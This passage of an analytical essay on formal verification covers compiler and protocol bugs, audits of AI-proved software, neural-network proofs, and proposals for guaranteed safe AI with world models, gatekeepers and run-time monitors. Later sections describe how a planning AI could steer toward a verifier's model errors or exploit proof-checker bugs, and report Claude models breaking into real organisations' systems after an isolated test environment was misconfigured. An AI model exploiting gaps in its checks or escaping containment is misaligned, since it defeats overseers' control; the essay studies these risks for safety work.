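| Not classified | 13 | 43 | a handful of crashes |

CompCert's six front-end bugs were all in unproved code. In one, the compiled program gave the wrong answer when it compared −1 with a number that was 0 or 1. The two back-end bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. Neither produced a faulty program, because the assembler rejected the oversized numbers.

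If CompCert's eight classified bugs had been distributed like LLVM's, about four would have been in the middle end. Csmith found none there, and it is unlikely to have missed them because Yang and colleagues had tuned it to find middle-end bugs. However, Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result does not cover those.

CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

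### The key-reinstallation attack on Wi-Fi

WPA2 is the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks used in the 2010s. When a phone joins a network, it agrees on a key with the router in a four-way handshake:

1. The router sends a random number.
2. The phone sends a random number of its own. Each side combines both numbers with a shared secret, such as one based on the Wi-Fi password, to compute the same key.
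3. The router tells the phone to install the key. The phone starts using it and sets a counter, called a nonce, to 0. The nonce goes up by one with every message the phone encrypts.
4. The phone confirms, and the router installs the key too.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker positioned between a phone and a Wi-Fi router can block message 4 of the WPA2 handshake. The router receives no reply, so it sends message 3 again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and resets the nonce to 0, so it encrypts new messages with nonces it has already used with that key.

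This is dangerous because WPA2's main encryption method uses the key and nonce to generate a stream of bits k, and combines it with the message p by exclusive or (⊕) to give the encrypted message c = p ⊕ k. If two messages share the same stream, then

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

An attacker who can guess p₁, perhaps because it is a standard web request, can compute p₂ without learning the key. With one of the three encryption options, reusing nonces also lets the attacker forge messages in both directions.

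According to Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a 2005 analysis showed that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages, and separate proofs showed that the encryption is secure provided that nonces never repeat. The KRACK attack leaves the key secret but makes nonces repeat, so it contradicts neither result. Vanhoef (2017) points out that nobody had proved the combination secure, and that the handshake model left out retransmitted messages. The property proved for the handshake also did not require the phone to install each key only once, although the encryption proof depended on this.

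The first repairs also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally that their countermeasures would work, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In *Release the Kraken* (2018), Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both, partly by using messages meant for devices in sleep mode.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. It includes retransmissions, sleep mode and the encryption, and lets the attacker exploit repeated nonces. The model is vulnerable without countermeasures, but Cremers and colleagues proved that with some of the later ones, the keys stay secret and an attacker cannot impersonate either side in the handshake. Their proof covers only the design, so it cannot detect implementation mistakes like those Vanhoef and Piessens also found, in devices that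 reused the handshake's random numbers or accepted old messages.

### Audits of recent software, some of it proved by AI

de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that testing gives confidence while proof gives a guarantee, and that AI will make proofs cheap enough for ordinary software. De Moura is the chief architect of the proof assistant Lean, which is also a programming language. One of the first large examples is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. A central theorem covers any data smaller than one gigabyte:

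decompress(compress(data)) = data.

In April 2026, the author of kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. The author first removed the theorems so that the agent would not know about the proofs and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105.8 million runs, and found no memory faults in the proved code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

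- The code that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs, trusted the file size stated in the archive. A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve the memory.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on, adds 24 bytes to each request for this kind of memory. For a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and allows the program to write far more.

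The lean-zip theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker can supply any file. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, without compressing anything. Other evidence therefore matters, such as the AI-written version passing zlib's test suite, according to Lean (2026).

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with the cryptographic library HACL*, which has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the connecting code.

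Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library. Symbolic Software (2026) disputed this the same day, reporting two errors in a libcrux specification and one in a proof. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) later listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

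These four do not necessarily mean the running code was wrong. The developers test it against standard examples, which would probably reveal a wrong constant. But if the code was right and its specification was wrong, no valid proof could have shown that they matched, so some step of the proof must have been missing or assumed. Kobeissi's count comes from a public dispute with the developers, although they have fixed several bugs and credited Kobeissi with reporting two, according to GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26*.

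Proof checkers have also had bugs in their core. On 25 July 2026, someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, and an independent checker accepted it. A malicious program could make the kernel accept any statement, true or false, according to the release notes for the repair (Lean, 2026). Six days earlier, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for that version (Lean, 2026).

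Both exploits required deliberate effort, and someone writing a proof in good faith is unlikely to trigger either bug. The bugs matter more when the proof comes from an untrusted source, which could include an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof.

### How far the comparison applies to neural networks

Fonseca and colleagues suggest that proved components did so well because such a component can violate its intended property only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains a matching one. This protection is only as good as the specification. CompCert's proof requires the compiled program to behave like the source program, so almost any mistake in a proved stage would make the proof fail.

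Most neural network properties, such as local robustness and the aircraft networks' φ3, constrain much less of the behaviour that matters than CompCert's proof does. A proof that a network stays within a control envelope is closer to CompCert's, because it rules out every collision in the environment model. For such properties, I expect proof to remove most of the faults it covers, as it did in the compiler.

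The faults in the assumptions apply more directly to neural networks. Verdi's developers assumed that a request arrives in one piece, and the racing-car proof relied on every laser ray returning to the sensor. But the software assumption was much easier to check, because documentation describes how networks and disks may behave, and a fuzzer can reproduce much of that behaviour. The code at these interfaces was also only a few hundred lines long in most cases. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that focus on this code and detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found, although they designed the tests afterwards.

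No document lists everything a camera may see on a runway, let alone everything that a world model for an advanced AI system would have to cover. The repairs also differ, because CompCert's developer could extend the proof to the faulty front end, which was code, whereas engineers cannot extend a proof to a reflective wall. They can add reflections to the sensor model, as Waite and colleagues did, but they still have to measure whether the new model matches the hallway.

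## World models in proposals for guaranteed safe AI

A proof that a compiler is correct needs an accurate description of a programming language and a processor. Some researchers want similar guarantees for advanced AI systems, whose surroundings may include people, markets and living things. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex.

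### The world model, the specification and the verifier

In this proposal, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.
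- The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, by a proof or by a bound on the probability of harm.

The properties in the opening section relate a network's inputs to its outputs, while this kind of guarantee relates an AI's outputs to their consequences. For a proposed output a, a simple version reads

P_w(harm | a) ≤ p for every w in W,

where W is a set of world models and p is the highest acceptable risk. If reality behaves like one of the models in W, the bound also holds in reality.

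The verifier can check what an AI proposes without analysing the AI's own network, which could be huge and understood by nobody. For example, an AI could propose a schedule for a power grid along with a proof that the schedule is safe, and a small program, the gatekeeper, would check the proof before anyone used the schedule.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

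| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from templates |
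| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Fuzzing that sees only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Tests that would eventually cover every input |
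| 7 | | Everything people might want | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI call for a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level for one component does not make up for a low level for another. The taxiing proof used a verifier at about level 9, but its camera model was a trained black-box generator, which is level 1.

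Models that engineers write by hand would reach level 4 or 5. The proposal cites work including a 2020 paper by Ivanov and colleagues as evidence that engineers can already write adequate models where the environment is known or controllable. That paper is presumably the racing-car work, whose sensor model was easy to read and audit but left out reflections.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path that guarantees control of human-level general AI. Both also signed the 2024 proposal, which recommends a portfolio of methods and allows probability bounds where a full proof is out of reach. Their 2023 plan puts more weight on hardware, such as chips and sensors proven to reveal tampering, and on replacing neural networks with ordinary verified software.

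*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports progress on the software part. AI systems asked to write code together with a proof succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

### How the proposal handles a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to contain errors, and one of their answers is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan is proved safe in the model for n steps, they conclude that the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37% when ε is 0.001, and raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001.

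The formula assumes that ε is an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step, given that none has happened yet. If ε is instead the overall error rate at each step, the chance of an error-free run over n steps is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − nε. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is zero, and the actual chance is also zero if every run contains exactly one error, equally likely to occur at any step. Using either bound requires a value for ε.

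Probabilities are hard to assign to human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest listing actions each person might take and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them, as Julian and Kochenderfer did with the intruder's turns.

Experts would audit the world models, and language models could help by writing them as readable programs. While the AI runs, a monitor would check for signs that the world model is inaccurate and hand control to a trusted backup system if it found any. Operators could also approve the AI's plans for only a short period at a time, which makes each proof easier.

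One argument that adequate world models can exist is that an AI could only take over if it could make complicated plans that reliably work, and in that case accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's model might not be adequate for verification. People might be unable to read it, and it would need to be right about only one plan, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the verifier approves.

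The second argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and Li and colleagues' survey showed how often papers leave such assumptions out. But the racing-car case shows that people can write down a model without noticing what it omits.

### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson, in a 2024 essay, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, made the most detailed cases against the proposal. Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's 17 authors, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

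Dickson's main objection is that nobody can model the things that matter most. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Society is no easier to model, because someone predicting whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation cannot know who will read the answer or what they will do with it.

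Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being precise. A model that gives only an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, it might be enough to reject any virus with a protein that could help it enter a human cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, because over-approximation usually rules out some safe cases.

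The virus example shows how such a model could be much simpler than a simulated body. However, the example covers only infection, while the specification in the 2024 proposal also includes toxic chemicals and other harmful substances. The check also needs a reliable model of which proteins let a virus into a cell. Ammann concedes that the wider plan is too hard for current capabilities.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds discusses a related example from Tegmark and Omohundro, a DNA synthesis machine that must prove its products safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers, in a comment on Ammann's essay, that they meant something simpler, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else.

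That property is much more realistic because proving it requires hardly any biology. The board makes the biological judgement instead of building it into the proof, so the guarantee can only be as good as the list. The safety net for collision avoidance had the same limitation, since it could only be as safe as the lookup table it reproduced.

Dickson also points out that a perfect model of physics would still need data about the starting conditions. In 2024, researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that only precise predictions need complete data, and that a guarantee often needs just an upper limit on some quantity. In a chaotic system, however, small differences grow quickly, and such limits soon become too loose to be useful. Ammann accepts that the approach suits domains that chaos does not dominate.

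A more basic objection concerns the physical world. Dickson cites the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers used formal verification to check the design of its landing computer. That check did not cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. Even with a proof that a machine was safe, a buyer would still need to know that the actual machine matched the one in the proof.

Martinez Suñe replies that Dickson is wrong to describe the goal as a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to identify the machine. These could show that a machine is the one described in the proof and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its surroundings match the world model.

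In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds says of the whole proposal that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working directly on the threats they worry about, and also calls the weights of large AI models intractable to verify. Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but notes that the gatekeeper does not need to verify them.

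Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's essay, adds that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of current and near-future AI to argue that it is important. This seems largely right. Ammann says the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, but presents it as a way to use AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. These positions are consistent only if people confine such systems to narrow tasks. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work those tasks make up. That share may determine whether companies would accept the restriction.

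The same comment argues that run-time monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This argument is less convincing, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can partly check whether it is.

### What ARIA has built, changed and dropped

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and Ammann now directs it. The original plan had three parts:

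| Part | Original plan | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and tools | A language and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Continues with a wider scope and more money |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop the AI that would use the tools | Cancelled, with the money moved to the tools |
| Applications | Safeguarded products for fields such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications | Second round dropped, first-round projects allowed to finish, and eight cybersecurity projects added |

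ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list names 22 theory projects. Many study how to combine different kinds of model or represent uncertainty that cannot be reduced to a single probability. In April 2025, nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One first-round project covers pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library and mathematical models of how supply chains work.

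Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the machine-learning part ended because general AI models had improved faster than expected, so a specialised team would probably have added little. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives a similar reason for dropping the second round of physical applications. ARIA had wanted to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chat interface, but decided that high-risk AI was likely to become openly available anyway.

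In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. The eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

Dropping the second round removed the most direct test of whether world models work for physical systems, although none of the reasons given was that they had failed. Neither the May plan nor the December programme page reports a finished physical system with a safety guarantee. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its team still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as its tools improve.

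Software is an easier place to start because its environment is easier to describe and test, as the audits of verified programs showed. The revised plan is also less ambitious about science. The 2024 proposal included an AI that designs interventions to "verifiably stabilise" the climate. For climate and epidemic models, the 2026 plan suggests that the verifier might have to check consistency instead of correctness.

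Ammann also expects the main risk to shift to the specifications and assumptions as AI makes proofs easier to produce. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to help people audit both, such as showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### What carries over from controllers and perception

The aircraft and car studies tried most of the proposal's answers to model error on a small scale.

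Conservative models worked when the system had enough margin, as in vertical collision avoidance, but the proof for horizontal avoidance held only for slight turns by the intruder. A model that includes people has a much larger set of possible behaviours. If a plan must be safe whatever people do, the verifier will probably reject most plans that have much effect on them.

Probabilistic models had a different weakness. The collision and taxiing models both treated successive errors as independent. Modelers could make this mistake in far more places in a world model of an economy, and it matters most in a crisis, when many things fail together.

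Expert review can catch errors in what a specification or model states, but it can miss what was left out. The experts who wrote the collision-avoidance properties still left gaps, and an expert auditing a supply-chain model could likewise approve every equation without considering a port strike.

Proofs over a short time horizon, combined with a backup controller, worked well for highway driving. Ammann describes a similar design in which the verifier looks as little as two steps ahead and checks only that the system stays in states from which a simple backup controller can recover. This requires a backup and a reliable way to tell which states are recoverable, which stopping distance provides for a car. No controller can reverse an AI's recommendation of a drug whose side effects appear after ten years.

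Several of the tools should carry over to advanced AI. Perception contracts, for example, can also be written for inputs other than camera images. Engineers could prove that a power grid stays within its limits as long as the demand forecast is within 3% of actual demand, and then measure how often the forecast is that accurate.

Measuring conformance is harder outside a simulator. A grid operator that makes one forecast every half hour would need 39 years to collect the 690,000 samples required in the landing example, and successive forecasts are not independent. For pandemics or financial crises, there may be only a few cases in a century.

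Assumption monitors also work in these proposals when the assumption is about something sensors can measure in time to respond, such as the frequency of a power grid. They do not help much with slow or hidden effects.

Vacuity checks need the fewest changes because they concern the logic of a specification, not its subject. An engineer can check whether any possible world satisfies the assumptions. An equivalent of the mutation check would replace the AI's plan with one that everybody agrees is harmful. If the verifier still approves it, the model or the specification is missing something. This check only tests for harms that somebody has thought of.

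The methods that produced the actual proofs depend much more on simple physics. The taxiing proof needed a grid of 16,384 cells for two variables, and an equally fine grid for ten variables would have about 10²¹ cells. The highway proof avoided a grid because the laws of motion provide a short formula for when a car can still stop, but nobody has such a formula for whether a supply chain can still recover.

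Power grids are a promising middle case. They have many variables, but engineers understand the physics and can divide a grid into parts with a contract for each. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this compositional approach. It may fail where the parts affect one another in ways the contracts omit.

### When the AI can search for errors in its world model

An AI that plans uses a world model to predict the results of many possible actions, then chooses the action with the best predicted result. If the model wrongly predicts a good result for an action, the AI is more likely to choose it. Planning can therefore steer the AI toward the model's errors, whereas the landing aircraft did not look for lighting that would confuse its camera.

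Suppose a verifier's world model wrongly approves one plan in a million. If the AI picks a plan at random, the risk is one in a million. Now suppose it compares three million plans and picks the cheapest, and the wrongly approved plans look cheapest because the model leaves out the damage they do. The chance that at least one is among the three million, and so that the AI picks a harmful plan, is

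1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This can happen even if the AI has no bad intentions. The ε in the earlier formula also now depends on how hard the AI searches, so it is no longer a fixed property of the model. Selvaraj and colleagues' faulty car controller is an example of what the AI might find. The controller was provably safe because the model moved the obstacle out of its way, and a planner trained in that model would have no reason to brake.

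Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem for specifications, where it is known as Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks harm in ordinary situations may stop doing so once an AI optimises against it. A participant in the debate about Dickson's essay made a similar point about bridges. Design rules work well for engineers who want a bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still build one that did.

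If reality is within a conservative model's set W, the guarantee covers every approved plan, including one that a hostile AI found after years of searching. A measured error rate gives no such protection, because it describes only the situations that testers sampled. But sampling is also the main way to find out whether reality is within W.

Ammann suggests requiring the AI to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it could pass on at most one bit of information. This would stop it from choosing among acceptable plans for hidden reasons, but it would not correct errors in the world model. An obvious way to make the answer unique is to ask for the cheapest safe plan, and a faulty model may be most wrong about that plan.

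An AI can also reach a part of the world that its designers believed was closed off. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated test environment to the internet. The incidents did not involve a proof, but the assumption of isolation failed unnoticed. Anthropic did not identify the earliest incident, from January 2026, until August.

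One practical response is to search for errors in the world model at least as hard as the AI might. A directed search like Bak and Tran's can find failures far faster than random simulation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding call of mid-2026 included a separate track for teams that attack the verified software. Those teams can attack the real program as often as they like, but testers of a world model for an economy or an ecosystem would mostly have to compare it with past data or with another model, which may share its mistakes.

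## Solver error and modelling error compared across the cases

An imprecise solver and a wrong model both leave some risk after a proof. A short calculation makes the two comparable.

### The risk that remains after a proof

Let A mean that every assumption behind a proof holds. Then

P(failure) = P(failure | A) P(A) + P(failure | not A) P(not A).

If the proof is valid and covers every operating state, no failure can happen while A holds, so the first term is zero. The second term is at most P(not A). The chance of failure is therefore no greater than the chance that an assumption is false.

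*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied this formula to catastrophic risks, such as an accident at a particle accelerator. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million. It would still be about one in a million if the report had concluded that a catastrophe was impossible.

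"Probing the Improbable" separates errors of theory, model and calculation. One of its examples of model error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Checking a proof certificate removes nearly all errors of calculation, but it would not detect that a reaction was missing from the model.

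Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, develops a similar idea, introduced by Bev Littlewood, for software. Software is "perfect" if it will never fail. Perfection is stronger than correctness, because correct software only has to meet its written requirements, which may be wrong. If we pessimistically assume that imperfect software always fails, a program's chance of failure is at most its chance of being imperfect.

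P(not A) can measure how often an assumption fails or how unsure engineers are that it holds. Rain might make an assumption false on 1% of trips. Or engineers might be 99% sure that they measured the brakes correctly, in which case the assumption is false on every trip or on none. The average risk is the same, but in the second case a whole fleet could fail in the same week.

### A loose solver against a false assumption

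Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of a car's trips pass through states that a loose solver left unproved, and that an assumption is false on 1% of trips. Suppose also that a third of the trips fail when the assumption is false, about the rate at which the verified racing cars crashed in the uncovered hallway (23 of 70 runs). The false assumption then contributes 1% × 33% = 0.33% to the chance of failure.

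The loose solver contributes 99% × 5% × q, where q is the share of unproved trips that fail even though the assumptions hold:

| What engineers know about the unproved trips | q | Risk from the loose solver | Risk from the false assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so they assume the worst | 100% | 4.95% | 0.33% |
| One in 15 fails | 6.7% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 3,000 random tests produced no failure | at most 0.1% | at most 0.005% | 0.33% |
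| A safe backup takes over | 0% | 0% | 0.33% |

The comparison depends mostly on q, which engineers can estimate with little effort. The first term concerns only trips on which the model is right, so they can run the tests in the model itself, though those tests can't measure the 1%.

The camera-braking benchmark gives a measured value for a quantity like q. Cai and colleagues left 3,868 of 10,000 starting cells undecided, and their simulations found failures in another 3,463. When Akinwande and colleagues later decided every cell, they found unsafe states in 3,464. If the two studies analysed the same system, at most one of the 3,868 undecided cells (about 0.03%) was unsafe, so the loose bounds left almost no unsafe cells undetected, at least with generated images.

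This calculation assumes that nobody chooses the state. An attacker, or an AI that searches for gaps in a proof, would seek out the worst unproved state, so q could approach 100% even if only a few unproved states are unsafe.

### Visible and silent failures

A loose solver's "unknown" results point to particular states, so engineers know where to test more or use a backup. In the taxiing study, Katz and colleagues plotted the unproved cells in red. Sometimes the cause is also obvious. Any reader would suspect loose bounds when Cai and colleagues' simplest method could not prove that a nearly stationary car about 60 m from an obstacle was safe.

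A wrong model gives no such hint, and nothing in the racing car's verification results pointed to reflective walls.

Solver error can also go unnoticed. A summary can hide undecided results. Certified accuracy, for example, counts undecided images together with those that are not robust. An unsound verifier can also wrongly report that a property holds, with no sign of the error.

Rushby considers an unsound tool much less likely than a mistake in the specification. From personal experience, Rushby ranks the dangers as follows:

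1. Someone formalises the requirements, design or assumptions wrongly.
2. The formal analysis leaves something out, such as the step from a verified design to running code.
3. The verification tool is unsound, which Rushby calls "a distant third".

For a system allowed a 10⁻⁴ probability of imperfection, Rushby would assign about 10⁻⁵ to an unsound tool and divide most of the rest between the other two sources of imperfection. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified distributed systems, three of them in the tools, which roughly fits this ranking. But only two were in specifications, and bug counts are not probabilities of failure.

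Rushby's ranking leaves out the danger that the requirements were wrong to begin with, although this seems to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. Rushby has in mind small safety monitors whose requirements come directly from the safety case for the whole system. For a camera network, writing the requirement is much of the difficulty, so leaving out this danger would ignore a large part of the risk. A budget of 10⁻⁴ also looks far out of reach for a camera network, since 1.4% of estimates in the simulated landings broke the perception contract.

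The visibility of an error probably also affects how much time teams spend on it. An engineer sees the solver time out every day and can measure each improvement, but gets no daily report of what the sensor model is missing. I therefore expect teams to spend too much time on solvers unless they correct for this.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the proof covers | What failed or could fail | Error responsible | How people found it | Would a more exact solver have helped? |
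|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance networks | Single advisories | Aircraft collided in simulation even with perfect sensors | Weak properties | Exact backward search | Not with the original proofs, which were already exact |
| Vertical collision avoidance | Separation of at least 390 ft | A three-second pilot delay removed the guarantee | Pilot model | Repeating the proof with the delay | No, a solver about 50 times faster gave the same result |
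| Racing car | Distance from the walls for 7 seconds | Verified controllers crashed in 23 of 70 uncovered runs | Observation model | Hardware runs | No |
| Taxiing by camera | Staying on the runway with generated images | A related network followed a side marking off the runway | Observation model | Search with simulator images | No |
| Braking by camera | Safe stops from 2,669 of 10,000 cells | 3,868 cells stayed undecided | Loose bounds | "Unknown" results | Yes, later analysis decided every cell |
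| Landing by camera | A safe approach if perception meets its contract | 410 of 30,000 estimates broke the contract | Observation model | Simulated flights | Partly, since tighter bounds allow a wider contract |
| Highway driving | Any controller that follows the braking rule | A network crashed in 99.6% of emergency-stop tests | Simulator that did not match the specification | Simulation | Yes, after retraining it found 11,059 faulty regions that tests had missed |
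| Traffic-sign classifier | Small pixel changes | Accuracy was 81.50% on Chinese signs, against 96.45% on German ones | Input region | Tests on new data | No |
| Photo classifier with altered weights | A formula over real numbers | 7.9% of certificates were false | Arithmetic | Search on the running network | Only if it modelled rounding |
| Hand-written car controller | Never hitting an obstacle | The car would hit a parked one | Environment model | Extra proof obligation | No |
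| Distributed systems | Keeping copies of data consistent | 11 of 16 bugs were in unverified connecting code | Mostly the environment model | Code review and fuzzing | No |

Most of the errors in the table are modelling errors, but this is weak evidence of how common they are, because a verified car hitting a wall usually makes a more interesting paper than a solver running out of time. The last column is better evidence that when the model or the property was wrong, a tighter bound on the same problem would seldom have revealed the error.

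An exact analysis can still contain a modelling error. Bak and Tran proved that a version of the collision-avoidance system with rounded inputs is safe at high ownship speeds, but they checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s can cross the 1,000-ft-wide collision zone in half a second. The search would probably detect the collision in a similar encounter that began slightly earlier or later, but the networks might give different advice in that encounter, so the proof does not strictly rule out a collision between checks. Bak and Tran note that a standard method that enlarges the starting set could extend their analysis to continuous time.

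### The case for exact solvers

Exact solvers reduce the number of unknown results, and their counterexamples can also expose a bad property. Property φ2 failed on 35 of the 36 collision-avoidance networks tested because the property itself was wrong. An incomplete verifier might have returned "unknown" for those 35 networks, which would not have revealed the error.

However, a property that is too weak produces no counterexample, so exact proofs of φ3 did not reveal that the aircraft could still collide. Rushby proposes challenging a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and checking that statements that should be false yield counterexamples. When people ran tools for doing this on a set of specifications in Z, a formal notation, they found flaws in most of them, including some from industry. Exact solvers suit this work well, but someone still has to think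 of the right challenge.

Exact answers also show whether the network is faulty or the proof is too weak. An earlier simulation study of the collision-avoidance networks included errors in sensing and control, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 10⁻⁴. Bak and Tran point out that such a result does not show whether those errors or the networks caused the collisions. They found collisions without such errors, so the networks were at fault in at least some cases. In the braking study, a team without the exact answer might have retrained a controller that was already safe in nearly all the undecided cells.

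A team might also change the controller to suit the solver. When Cai and colleagues reduced the braking controller's update rate from 20 to 5 times a second, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the bounds had fewer steps in which to grow. But the slower controller was slightly more dangerous, as the number of cells in which simulation found failures rose by 4.4%. An exact solver would remove this reason for slowing the controller.

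The argument that bears most directly on modelling error concerns the size of the input region. Engineers often deal with an uncertain model by widening the region, and this loosens the bounds of an incomplete verifier. The toy network from the opening section shows the effect. Suppose the output limit is 2.5, and engineers widen the region from [0, 2] to [0, 3] because the sensor may read up to 1 too high:

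| Region | True maximum of f | Upper bound from interval arithmetic | Does the bound prove f(x) ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | yes |
| [0, 2] | 1 | 2 | yes |
| [0, 3] | 2 | 4 | no |

The property is true on all three regions. Widening the region doubled both the true maximum and the gap between that maximum and the bound, so the bound no longer proved the property. A complete verifier would still prove it, so here the better model makes exact solving more valuable.

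The aircraft studies support this argument only in part. Julian and Kochenderfer widened the cells in their horizontal system to allow for position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder. The solver took about 100 times as long, and they could no longer prove safety. But they trace the failure to the networks, which in many of the wider cells could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, and so might keep reversing their advice until the aircraft collided. They suggest penalising reversals more heavily in training or limiting them with a rule. Exact solving alone would probably not have restored the proof, though it might have shown whether a collision could really happen.

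The racing car case is better evidence. The proof with reflections took nearly three years of computing, compared with about 90 hours without them, although it also included extra networks. A better solver would probably have let Waite and colleagues use their more accurate reflection classifier.

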